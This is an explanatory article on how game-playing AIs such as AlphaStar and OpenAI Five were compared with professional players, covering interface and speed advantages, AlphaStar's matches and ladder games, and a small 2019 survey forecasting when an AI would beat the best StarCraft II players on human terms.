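# When could AI beat the best humans at a video game on human terms? The forecasts and the evidence

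## What advantages have game-playing AIs had over their human opponents?

A computer program beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Complex video games came next. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won its first matches against professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, from the company OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions of the team game Dota 2. Many players and researchers objected that neither program had played on human terms. Both read the state of the game as numbers, while their opponents had to look at a screen, and both gave orders without a mouse. Forecasters had already been asking when an AI would win without such help, and still are. The meaning of their answers depends on which kinds of help they rule out.

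An *agent* is an AI program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. An *interface* is how a player, human or machine, receives information from the game and sends commands to it. A *caveat* is any difference in interface, speed, rules or match conditions that, rather than better play, could explain an AI's win.

Interfaces matter because they can change what the game is. Choi (2020), one of AlphaStar's developers, illustrates this with chess in the thesis *AlphaStar*. Without a clock, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while a time limit of one microsecond makes it an exercise in writing fast code, with hardly any room for planning. Physical skills matter little in board games. A person typed the board position into AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and placed its stones. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, point out that a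 camera and a robotic arm would not have made AlphaGo a better player or the match fairer. In a video game, however, seeing and clicking are a large part of what the best players are good at.

### One decision in StarCraft II

StarCraft II, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, is a war game, usually for two players. Each starts with a small base and a dozen workers, who gather resources for buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players act at the same time instead of taking turns. They see only the ground near their own units, and "fog of war" covers the rest, so they have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is building. The map is much larger than the screen. A movable window, the *in-game camera*, shows one part of it in detail, and a small overview map in the corner gives a rough picture of the whole. A player may have to command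 hundreds of units while running an economy. Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, studied 3,360 players and found an average of 1,635 moves per player per game, against about 40 in chess.

Suppose enemy soldiers reach the edge of a base while its owner is looking at something else. A human has to notice new dots on the overview map, move the camera there, recognise the attackers and decide what to do. The player then has to select some defenders, press M for "move" and click on a spot. Every step takes time, and most can go wrong.

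*Psychomotor Performance in Esports Players* (Szabo, Stoian and colleagues, 2026) timed several parts of this path in regular players of League of Legends, another mouse-and-keyboard game. With the right hand, the players took 184 milliseconds on average to click when a red screen turned green, and 389 milliseconds to move the cursor to a target and click on it. They took 556 milliseconds to pick the correct response to a stimulus. Professionals may well be quicker, since *Biomarkers of professional cybersportsmen* found them faster than novices in every kind of response it measured. But StarCraft II at its faster setting updates 22.4 times a second, so the game updates about a dozen times while a player spends half a second choosing a response.

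A program connected to the game's software skips most of that path. The software sends it each new unit's type, position and health, the agent's neural network computes a response, and the software carries it out. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) describes the difference in how orders are given. To move a unit, a human presses M, perhaps holds Shift to queue the order, and then clicks, whereas the program does all of this with a single function call. DeepMind and Blizzard had designed even this interface to stay close to the human one.

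### What the agent sees

*Game-state access* means that the agent receives lists of units, positions and attributes from the game's software instead of an image. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 such values at each step. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they wanted to study strategy more than vision, and that drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed many times over. They acknowledge that the agent saw all the information at once, while a human has to click around for it, but they doubt that this biased the comparison much.

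An agent can win fights against a human who follows the same rule because it has better information. For example, any experienced player knows to attack the enemy who is about to die. An agent that sees every health value at once can apply this rule perfectly throughout the game, while a human has to click on the units one at a time to read the same numbers in the middle of a fight.

The alternative is *screen input*, where the agent receives only the picture a human player sees. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play a capture-the-flag mode of the shooter Quake III from pixels and game points alone. The agents won more often than strong human players.

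Some interfaces fall between raw game data and the picture a person sees. The 2017 StarCraft II software supplied "feature layers", simplified maps that each show one property, such as unit type or hit points. They look like images, but an agent that reads them never has to recognise a soldier from its picture. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes later software that could also supply the rendered picture. Even playing from pixels does not make the two sides equal. Canaan and colleagues note that a program can judge from pixels whether a target is within range far more accurately than a person can. People have an advantage too, because someone who sees a spider and a coin on the screen for the first time already has a good idea which one to pick up.

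How much of the map an agent sees does not depend on the format of its input. An agent that reads unit lists may still have to move a camera, or it may see the whole map at once. Seeing the whole map does not normally include seeing through the fog of war, though some of StarCraft II's built-in computer opponents do cheat in that way. *TStarBot-X* (2020), another StarCraft II agent, removed the camera restriction because learning was easier without it.

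An agent that sees the whole map at once has an advantage over a human, who must divide attention between parts of it. Thompson, Blair and Henrey (2014), in *Over the Hill at 24*, count about 300 cycles per game in which a player shifts the view, takes in the new scene and acts on it, with a delay each time. An agent with the whole map in view doesn't need to shift, can fight on two fronts at once, and doesn't have to remember what was happening where it last looked. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports a direct test in which AlphaStar performed worse with a camera than without one.

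### What the agent does

OpenAI Five acted by naming an ability and a target, which the game then executed, instead of moving a cursor. Canaan and colleagues quote a journalist who compared it to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". Direct commands remove the time needed to move a hand and the risk of pressing the wrong key or clicking the wrong unit. A human player could choose the same action at the same instant and get a different result by clicking slightly to the left of the target.

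Some differences between AI and human controls have put the AI at a disadvantage. AlphaStar's commands used a coarse grid of map locations, which made it less accurate than a human inside the camera view, though more accurate outside it. A fair match may not require the AI to use a robot hand on a real mouse. Canaan and colleagues think that requiring this would pull researchers away from the interesting problems in games, and they mention simulated controls as a less extreme option.

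Speed has caused the most argument, partly because the usual measure, *actions per minute* (APM), is poor. It counts all of a player's commands, including many that do nothing. Vinyals and colleagues (2017) put humans at 30 to 300 APM, with professionals often spiking above 500. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a 2019 study for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa examined 15 professional replays. Players often reached 550 to 600 APM in five-second bursts outside combat, but their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350. Some of the fastest bursts came from holding down a key or switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders. Korzekwa also played a game with many pointless clicks, which raised the count from 50 APM to 130 while the play stayed about as good as before.

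*Effective APM* improves on raw APM by excluding repeated and pointless commands, but it still counts ordering a new worker the same as pulling one wounded soldier out of a crowd, which is much harder to do with a mouse. So an agent can match a human's APM, or stay below it, and still have a large advantage in the seconds that decide a battle.

Those seconds matter because good control can beat a bigger army. An army lasts longer if each damaged unit steps back just before it dies. Every good player knows this, but no human can act fast enough to do it for dozens of units at once. Older StarCraft programs were fast enough, at tens of thousands of actions a minute, but they still lost to good amateurs because the rest of their play was so weak. Speed can still make up for a lot of mediocre strategy, though nobody has established how much.

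*Reaction time*, the delay between an event on the screen and the player's first response to it, is also harder to compare than it looks. OpenAI Five responded 167 to 267 milliseconds after an event, and Berner and colleagues compare this with a human figure of 250 milliseconds from controlled experiments. They add that humans are probably slower than this in a real game of Dota. The players timed by Szabo and colleagues took three times as long to choose a response as to react to a colour change. Interrupting an enemy's spell is more like choosing a response, because the player must recognise the spell and pick the right counter. An agent that does this in a quarter of a second every time is faster than its human opponent, even if their reported reaction times look similar.

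### The rules, the match and the practice

Developers sometimes simplify the game. Dota 2 players choose from 117 characters, or "heroes", with different abilities, but OpenAI Five's matches used only the 17 it could play. The developers also removed several items that let a player control extra units, and they wrote fixed scripts for some of the agent's choices, such as the order it bought equipment in. The 2018 versions had even more restrictions. A strong amateur commenting on the forum thread *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot* was very impressed by the agent but thought the restrictions removed much of the long-term planning, such as choosing heroes and equipment to suit the enemy team.

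Reducing the game helps the agent in two ways. It may remove strategies that could have beaten the agent. The agent has also trained on the reduced version, while the professionals have spent years on the full game and some of what they learned no longer applies.

Match conditions can also give an AI an advantage. OpenAI Five beat the champion team, OG, two games to none. Berner and colleagues recognised that one short match is little evidence of whether people could find and exploit a weakness, so they opened the agent to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, and without them its win rate is still about 99%. However, 29 teams beat it, and according to Canaan and colleagues one team won ten games in a row. Given how rarely the agent lost, that streak looks much more like the result of a reliable trick than luck.

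An agent can win a best-of-three while being quite beatable, because an opponent who has never played it has very little time to find its weaknesses. Human champions have weaknesses too, but they notice when they keep losing to the same thing, while an agent that has stopped learning will keep losing to it. Garry Kasparov made a related complaint about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him at chess in 1997. He thought he should have received its earlier games before the match. AlphaStar was hidden even further in its later games on StarCraft II's public *ladder*, the ranking system that matches players of similar strength, because it played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues state that those games did not directly measure how it would hold up against repeated attempts to exploit it.

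The AIs have also had far more practice than their human opponents. OpenAI estimates that OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months. Thompson and colleagues report that StarCraft II professionals practise six to nine hours a day, six days a week, and often have a decade or more of experience in such games. Ten years at that rate comes to between two and a little over three years of uninterrupted play, and OpenAI Five had more than ten thousand times as much. AlphaStar had less practice than OpenAI Five. Korzekwa cites a maximum of 200 years for a single agent, or roughly ten million games.

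Whole-map vision and direct commands change the contest itself, and a developer can in principle remove them by changing the software around the agent. Extra practice doesn't change the contest, and it may lead the agent to better decisions, meaning ones that win more games. But a win doesn't show how the agent arrived at those decisions. A professional who meets an odd strategy may have to work out an answer on the spot, while the agent may have met something like it thousands of times in training. Its win would then be weak evidence that it reasons well about new situations, or that it learns as efficiently as a person does.

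There is a decent argument for ignoring the difference in practice. Canaan and colleagues observe that in contests between humans, people treat differences in experience as part of a player's skill. They also conclude that a completely fair match is impossible anyway, because the machine would have to be more or less a human, with a human body and a human life behind it. Practice can reasonably be left out when the question is whether an AI can outplay the best humans under the same conditions, but it is central to whether an AI can learn a game the way a person does.

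Many forecasts concern only the AI's interface and speed. In early 2019, for example, Korzekwa asked a small group about an agent with only screen pixels as input, human-level actions per minute (APM) and reaction speed, and results clearly better than those of the best humans. The question set no limit on training, so an agent with 45,000 years of practice would have qualified.

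## How did AlphaStar play, and why was its win disputed?

The conditions in Korzekwa's question reflect complaints about AlphaStar's first wins, in which it read the game's data directly and fought faster than people do. DeepMind tested two more versions in 2019, each with tighter limits, so AlphaStar's record gives a rough idea of how much its early advantages helped it.

StarCraft II has three playable factions, called "races": Terran, Protoss and Zerg. Most professionals specialise in one. AlphaStar's first opponents were Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a Zerg specialist, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist.

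| | December 2018 | January 2019 | Summer 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saw | Every visible unit on the map | Units on one screen at a time | Full details on one screen, fewer details elsewhere |
| Game | Protoss against Protoss, one map | Protoss against Protoss, one map | All three races, four maps |
| Training against other agents | Up to 14 days | 7 days | 44 days |
| Opponents | TLO and MaNa | MaNa | Ladder players |
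| Result | Won 10 of 10 | Lost its only game | Won 61 of 90 |

### Ten wins in December 2018

In early November 2018, someone at Blizzard's annual convention asked Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, whether they could play DeepMind's agent that day. Vinyals said it was "still a bit early in the research". On 12 December, AlphaStar beat TLO five games to none, and a week later it beat MaNa by the same score. DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. MaNa won an exhibition game during the broadcast, which left the professionals with one win in eleven games (Newcomb 2019, *Have Hope, Humanity*).

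TLO was a professional Zerg player, but he had to play Protoss because AlphaStar could only play Protoss against Protoss. According to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players*, he placed himself in the top 1% of Protoss players but would not claim to be at professional level. MaNa was a much better test because he was playing his own race. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, ranks him about 13th in the 2018 World Championship Series circuit, and adds that beating him did not make AlphaStar the stronger player in general.

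In DeepMind's announcement, Choi and the AlphaStar team wrote that the matches were played "without any game restrictions". That was true of the rules, since AlphaStar, unlike OpenAI Five, played the game without any simplification. The Escapist objected that the humans were the ones restricted. AlphaStar could play only one of the six possible pairings of races, and it had trained on a single map.

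MaNa also had little chance to learn from one game to the next. A professional can normally use the early games of a series to work out an opponent's habits, but "AlphaStar" was a group of agents with different styles, and DeepMind used a different one for each game.

### How the first agents learned

The December agents received data on every visible unit on the map and sent back direct commands. They took 350 milliseconds on average to act on an observation. David Silver, another of the project's leaders, called this "on the slow side of human players" (Synced, 2019). It is slow for a simple reaction, but faster than the half second or more that the League of Legends players needed to choose a response.

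DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate people by predicting each player's next action in recorded games. The resulting agent beat StarCraft II's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games, which put it at about gold league level, far below a professional.

DeepMind then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and the training process makes the choices that led to wins more likely. StarCraft II makes this difficult because its strategies beat each other in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that only plays its newest self can learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, without getting any better. So DeepMind set up a "league" in which agents also played frozen copies of older agents. To keep strategies varied, it gave the learning agents different goals, such as beating a particular rival or building more of one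 type of unit. Risky surprise attacks worked well at first, but later agents dropped them for other approaches, such as building extra workers to strengthen their economy. For the matches, DeepMind drew its agents from the mixture that was hardest for the rest of the league to exploit.

### Was AlphaStar winning by clicking faster?

Silver argued at the broadcast that AlphaStar could not be winning through speed, because it used fewer actions per minute (APM) than a professional. GamesBeat reported him saying that it was winning "by not clicking insanely" and by doing something much smarter. AlphaStar averaged 277 APM over the matches, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later, DeepMind updated its announcement to clarify that TLO's figure was so high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than either player's.

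In the second game against MaNa, which Korzekwa examined closely, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 and MaNa 615, but the two players were doing very different things at those peaks. MaNa reached his early in the game, while switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game.

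At that rate AlphaStar gave about 41 commands in five seconds. It moved units out of vulnerable spots, concentrated fire on the weakest enemies and lifted other enemies off the ground to disable them. Once most of MaNa's army was gone, it sent its units to attack his workers. It also kept production going in its own base. AlphaStar made few pointless commands, so its average rate over the whole game could be low even though it was extremely fast when speed mattered.

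Professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute (APM) in combat, and one of them won a tournament game without exceeding 215 in any of the fights Korzekwa measured. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at almost 500 APM or more over five seconds. Korzekwa found 14 occasions when it averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat, and six when it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. The top player Serral once matched that rate, with 100 commands in ten seconds, but about a third came from repeating one key to turn larvae into soldiers.

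Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, while warning that this was harder to establish than many critics assumed. There are several weaknesses in the method:

- Korzekwa chose the players from suggestions by Reddit users and a few friends, and used only 15 of the 51 replays collected, so the sample may have missed the fastest fighters.
- Korzekwa is not an expert player, and judged by eye whether someone was mainly fighting or doing something else.
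- The counting software could be a few seconds out of step with the game, which matters a lot when each measurement covers five seconds.
- The software left out camera movements, which take up a human's time but which AlphaStar did not need to make.

Some of these errors could make the professionals look faster than they were. Their highest combat figures tended to include commands for training new units, and Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM from fighting alone. Measurement error seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. But we can't tell from these figures whether AlphaStar would have lost at human speed. Testing that would have required a rematch in which only the speed limit changed, and DeepMind did not report one.

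Other critics reached similar conclusions. In *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Young relays Aleksi Pietikäinen's argument that AlphaStar's average effective APM was close to that of Serral, whom Pietikäinen called the fastest player in the world, but could spike to double Serral's speed in battles.

Fast control can also change which strategies work. AlphaStar often built large numbers of Stalkers, soldiers that can teleport a short distance. Another unit, the Immortal, is normally a strong counter to Stalkers, but a player who can teleport every wounded Stalker away just before it dies may beat the Immortals anyway. Such a player has less need to scout or adapt, because the usual counter no longer works. Vinyals and colleagues accepted the general point in their October 2019 paper, writing that StarCraft is designed around human limits on speed and that removing those limits changes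 the nature of the game.

Some of AlphaStar's speed advantage probably came from thinking faster. That part is reasonable to defend, since quick thinking is a large part of what separates professionals from amateurs. MaNa's fingers could clearly manage 600 commands a minute, so professionals may be slower in battle because they need time to decide which commands to give. Faster thinking is a less convincing explanation for orders that need an accurate click, since AlphaStar had no mouse to aim. Even if it explained the whole advantage, the wins would be weak evidence of better planning or strategy, which many observers wanted to know about.

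Choi and the AlphaStar team attributed the wins to better decisions, not to click rate, reaction time or the view of the whole map. They noted that AlphaStar switched between areas of the map about 30 times a minute, much like TLO and MaNa. They had also trained a version that had to move the in-game camera and a new version that saw the whole map. The two reached almost the same estimated *match-making rating* (MMR), StarCraft II's measure of skill, and both exceeded 7,000, well above TLO and MaNa.

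This comparison tested the effect of the camera but not of speed. It also relied on games against other AlphaStar agents. If none of those agents had learned some tactic that humans use, a new agent could reach a very high rating without being able to defend against that tactic.

### Why did the camera version lose?

MaNa played the camera version live during the January broadcast. He loaded a few soldiers into a flying transport and dropped them at the edge of AlphaStar's base. When AlphaStar brought its army back, MaNa picked them up and left, then did it again. AlphaStar sent Oracles, which cannot hit flying units, instead of building a single Phoenix, a flying fighter that could have shot the transport down. MaNa used the time to build an army with many Immortals, and won.

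Korzekwa considered three explanations for the loss:

- **The camera:** the agent couldn't cope with having to look around the map.
- **Training time:** seven days were too few.
- **Old flaws:** all the agents had obvious weaknesses, and MaNa needed six games to find one.

There is some evidence that the camera mattered. The version with the camera seemed worse than the December agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. Vinyals and colleagues tested the camera's effect directly, using agents trained only by imitation. Those agents beat the game's Elite opponent 96% of the time without a camera and 87% with one. That opponent is far weaker than MaNa, so the size of the effect against a professional is unknown.

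An extra week of training could also make an agent much stronger, at least against other agents. In league games, the agents that beat TLO lost 94% of the time to those that beat MaNa, which had trained for a week longer. The camera version had trained for about as long as the agents that beat TLO.

Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were the main causes, but found it hard to dismiss old flaws as another possible cause. An agent learns to respond only to the tactics that its training opponents use. If no agent in the league kept dropping soldiers and picking them up again, none would have learned how to respond, however long it trained. The later ladder games made this explanation more plausible, because agents with 44 days of training still made similar mistakes.

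More games could have separated the explanations. If MaNa had tried the same trick on the December agents and they had also marched back and forth, that would have shown the flaw existed before the camera was added. A rematch against a camera version trained for a second week would have tested the effect of training time, and games against a whole-map agent trained for only seven days would have shown whether the camera mattered when training was equal. Each test would have needed a series of games, since a single loss can happen for many reasons.

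More than one explanation may be correct. The December agents could have had the same weakness but controlled their armies well enough to win before anyone found it.

### The anonymous ladder games

In July 2019 Blizzard invited players on its European ladder to opt in to games against AlphaStar. DeepMind had trained new agents for all three races, again starting with imitation. It used 971,000 replays from roughly the top fifth of players, then refined the result on 16,000 games won by players with ratings above 6,200. The new league had three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat everyone. Nine "exploiter" agents were trained to find weaknesses, either in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The exploiters did not need to be good all-round players, because even a trick that worked only against the current Protoss agent would force that agent to learn an answer to it.

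AlphaStar depended heavily on human examples even after the imitation stage. DeepMind rewarded the agents for following openings from human games and penalised them for straying too far from human-like play. Without them, a random agent would almost never find the thousands of steps needed to build an air force and use it well. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues trained an agent with no human data, and it rated below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent.

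The team tested AlphaStar at three points in its training, over 360 games. The agents trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of players. After 27 days of league training, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5%. The final agents, after 44 days, played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. Those ratings put all three agents in Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

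These ratings are well below the 7,000 that DeepMind had estimated for its January agents. The comparison is loose because the newer agents had tighter limits and the older estimate came from DeepMind's internal league.

TLO's ladder rating is a better benchmark. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues calculated it from his latest 200 games and got 6,334, higher than any of the three agents' ratings. Under Blizzard's rating model, the stronger player wins with a probability of about Φ(*d*/568), where *d* is the difference in ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By that formula, TLO would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent, 69% against the Terran and 81% against the Zerg.

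A rating based on thirty games has a standard error of about 130 points or more, so the small gap between TLO and the Protoss agent means little. His 499-point gap with the Zerg agent is too large to be explained by chance. AlphaStar had beaten TLO 5–0 in December, but it would probably have been the underdog under tighter limits and with TLO free to play his own race.

DeepMind wanted opponents to treat AlphaStar like any other player, so it hid the agents behind ordinary-looking accounts. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed after 50 games that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. The replays also showed actions that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a person. According to Korzekwa, the suspected accounts also never saved groups of units under number keys,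 which skilled players do so that they can select them quickly. DeepMind then spread the final games over several accounts.

In the suspected AlphaStar games, the agents also made some odd decisions. They trapped themselves in their own bases with badly placed buildings, crowded their armies into dangerous narrow passages and stuck with failing tactics. A human who played like this would be unlikely to reach Grandmaster, so AlphaStar must have had large advantages elsewhere, perhaps in precise control or a well-run economy.

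### What the new limits left in place

The ladder version had a camera, but it restricted AlphaStar less than it restricts a human. Inside the camera view, AlphaStar received full details of every visible unit. Outside the view, it still received the owner, type and exact position of any enemy unit that its own units could see. A human sees only a dot on the overview map for an enemy unit outside the camera view. AlphaStar could also select its own units anywhere on the map, though it had to move the camera for certain actions, such as placing a building.

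AlphaStar still read lists of data instead of an image. The lists included things a human has to remember or infer, such as an enemy's armour upgrades, the time until a unit can attack again, and units hidden behind others on the screen.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. Choi and the AlphaStar team explain that one of these actions could combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game's counter records as up to three actions. The cap therefore allowed up to 792 actions per minute (APM) by the game's count, although camera movements used up part of it.

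The cap still allowed very fast fighting. A professional who reaches 350 APM in combat makes about 29 counted actions in five seconds. If each separate order takes two or three actions, that is 10 to 15 orders, while AlphaStar could give 22. However, AlphaStar may rarely have given that many. In the suspected AlphaStar replays that Korzekwa looked through, the highest peak was 380 APM, and it came outside combat. Korzekwa analysed these games less carefully than the earlier ones.

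Vinyals and colleagues compared effective APM over whole games. AlphaStar averaged between 183 and 211, depending on its race, and humans between 165 and 205. AlphaStar's highest peaks were 571 to 823, below the human peaks of 873 to 4,166. Vinyals and colleagues presented the lower peaks as a sign that the limits were fair, but they did not separate fights from the rest of the game. The human peak of 4,166 almost certainly came from something like holding down a key, so it doesn't show how fast people fight.

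AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation. It also set in advance when it would next observe the game, and waited 370 milliseconds on average. If an enemy appeared halfway through an average wait, AlphaStar would respond after roughly 300 milliseconds. If the enemy appeared just before an observation, the response could take little more than 110 milliseconds, which is faster than people react even to a simple change of colour. But AlphaStar sometimes waited several seconds between observations, and it would respond late to anything unexpected that happened in that time.

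The best evidence that AlphaStar did not depend entirely on speed comes from an experiment in the same paper. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different action limits, had them play a fixed set of other agents, and measured their strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

| Action limit, relative to AlphaStar's usual cap | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
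| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, and raising it made the agents worse. The researchers suggest that faster agents may have spent their training perfecting small manoeuvres and learned fewer strategies. TLO apparently said something similar at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019. The forum user youngjiddle (2019) linked to an interview with him and DeepMind, and another user who had watched it understood from it that AlphaStar became more strategic as its mechanical abilities got weaker.

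This result partly supports DeepMind's view, but it doesn't settle the argument about the December matches. The experiment covered only Protoss against Protoss on one map, with shorter training and only AI opponents. It also didn't include the December agents, which had trained with looser speed limits and a view of the whole map.

TLO, the professional player who approved the ladder version's limits, was by then working with DeepMind and was a co-author of the paper, so his judgement was informed but not independent. He said AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman, and that with a limited camera it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once. MaNa, who had also advised the team, said the limits made for compelling games but that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

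Blizzard had changed its selection of maps a few weeks before the test, and AlphaStar played only on the four of the seven that it had already trained on. Human players could also leave out up to three maps, so this was a minor concession. Rock Paper Shotgun, which interviewed the team, overstated what the team had tested when it wrote that AlphaStar could play on any map. It also wrote that AlphaStar could not beat the very best players.

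Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher and one of the paper's reviewers, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft AI so far but "not yet even close" to world-champion level. He thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen.

### Did AlphaStar ever beat Serral?

AlphaStar may have beaten one of the best players just after the paper came out, but the evidence is poor. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* describes how visitors to BlizzCon could play against it on 1 and 2 November 2019, on computers that Blizzard had set up. Two days later, a user in the forum thread where youngjiddle had posted reported that AlphaStar had beaten Serral 4–1, with both sides playing Zerg. Another user replied that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his own keyboard shortcuts. A third thought that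 Serral was playing as or against Protoss.

The missing shortcuts could have hurt Serral a great deal, and they didn't affect AlphaStar. Professionals give hundreds of commands a minute from memory, so an unfamiliar layout would slow him down and cause mistakes.

The disagreement about races also matters, because AlphaStar's Zerg agent had the lowest rating of the three. Going by the ladder ratings, even TLO, a weaker player than Serral, would lose four or more games out of five to that agent less than 1% of the time. Against the Protoss agent, TLO would lose that badly about 14% of the time. If the report of a 4–1 win with Zerg is right, the most likely explanations are that the conditions hurt Serral badly or that AlphaStar was better than its ladder rating suggested, but a few games at a convention are too few to tell which.

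DeepMind had already declared its StarCraft II challenge complete when the paper came out, and there is no record of a formal match between AlphaStar and Serral.

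## What did people expect after AlphaStar's win in 2019?

In early 2019, months before the ladder games, some people following AlphaStar expected an AI to overtake players like Serral within a year or two, even without AlphaStar's advantages. The clearest record is a survey Korzekwa ran in January and February. The median respondent thought it would take two years, or until early 2021.

The survey was informal. Korzekwa had not yet decided what to investigate and mainly wanted to know what people thought had determined the results of the matches. The respondents were Facebook friends, colleagues at AI Impacts, and a few members of a Facebook group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has a strong interest in AI. Twenty-two people replied, but two failed an attention check, which left 20 usable replies. Five respondents had ties to AI Impacts.

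On average, respondents rated their own expertise at 4.6 out of 10 in StarCraft II and 4.9 in AI. They seem to have been interested amateurs, though a few experts and many beginners could produce the same averages.

### What did the question rule out?

Korzekwa asked how many years it would be until an agent met all of these conditions:

- It receives only screen pixels as input.
- Its actions per minute (APM) and reaction speed are at human level.
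- It is "very clearly better than the best humans".
- It does this in public.

The conditions were meant to describe an AI that would convince almost anybody that StarCraft II was a solved game, and that didn't win for "boring" reasons such as speed. They also excluded results that a laboratory keeps private. AlphaStar's December wins, for example, would not have counted until DeepMind broadcast them in late January.

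The other conditions are less precise than they look. AlphaStar's average APM was below MaNa's, so a respondent who thought of averages could say that it already played at human speed. That respondent was forecasting little more than a version of AlphaStar that played from the screen. A respondent who thought of its bursts in battle would disagree, and was forecasting an agent that also had to win battles at a lower APM.

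"Very clearly better" is also ambiguous. An agent that wins 55% of its games against the world champion is the better player, but it would lose about four in ten best-of-five matches. If it won 75% of its games, it would lose only about one match in ten. Respondents could reasonably have had either agent in mind, and the stronger one might take years longer to build.

The question also did not mention a mouse, so an agent could have read the screen and sent its orders straight to the game's software. It did not require the agent to play all three races or cope with unfamiliar maps either. Korzekwa later summarised the answers as forecasts of an agent that could win "without any of the current caveats", a stricter condition than the one respondents saw.

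Korzekwa warned that the forecasting questions were not worded carefully enough to infer very much from the answers. The survey also asked about AlphaStar's "macro", which can mean the economic side of the game, among other things. Korzekwa threw out those answers because players used the word in at least three ways and the survey had not specified one.

### Two years or four?

Most respondents expected such an agent in about two years. A few thought it would take a little longer, and two thought it would take much longer. The median forecast was two years, or early 2021. The mean, which Korzekwa weighted by expertise, was a little under four years, or near the end of 2022.

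The two long answers probably explain most of this gap. Korzekwa did not list the individual answers, but an invented group of ten people shows how it can happen:

| Invented answers, in years | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| The same eight, plus 10 and 12 | 2 | 3.8 |
| The same eight, plus 10 and 50 | 2 | 7.6 |

If the most sceptical person says 50 years instead of 12, the mean can rise a lot, but the median hardly changes because it is the middle answer.

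We can also do a rough calculation for the real answers if we assume that all 20 people answered, each counted equally, and the mean was 3.8 years. The answers would then add up to 76 years. If 18 people averaged between two and two and a half years, the other two must have averaged between 15 and 20 years.

The weighting makes this less certain, because someone who claims twice as much expertise counts twice as much in the weighted mean. Suppose everyone in the second invented group rates their expertise at 4 out of 10, except the person who answered 12 years. If that person claims an 8, the mean rises from 3.8 to 4.5 years. If they claim a 1, it falls to 3.1. In the real survey, the two sceptics may have had more or less influence than the others. Korzekwa found that weighting made almost no difference to the results of some other questions, but did not report the same check for this forecast.

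The median is the better summary of what a typical respondent expected, but it isn't a good reason to dismiss the two sceptics, who may have noticed a difficulty that the others missed. It also doesn't imply a 50% chance of success by early 2021, because Korzekwa asked for a single number of years. One person may have given the most likely date, and another a date by which they felt fairly sure.

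### How far can 20 answers be trusted?

The small number of replies is a weakness, but probably not the worst one. If the respondents had been a random sample from a larger population, a 95% confidence interval for its median would run from the sixth-lowest answer to the sixth-highest. Most respondents said about two years, so those two answers were probably close together.

But this was not a random sample. Friends and colleagues tend to read the same articles and hear the same arguments, so 20 of them may hold far fewer than 20 independent opinions. People who complete a long questionnaire about AlphaStar are also likely to be unusually interested in it, and perhaps unusually impressed by it. StarCraft professionals or computer vision researchers might have answered quite differently.

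Korzekwa thought the answers broadly matched the results of a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but AI Impacts had been involved in the 2016 survey, and some of the respondents with ties to the organisation may have remembered the earlier results.

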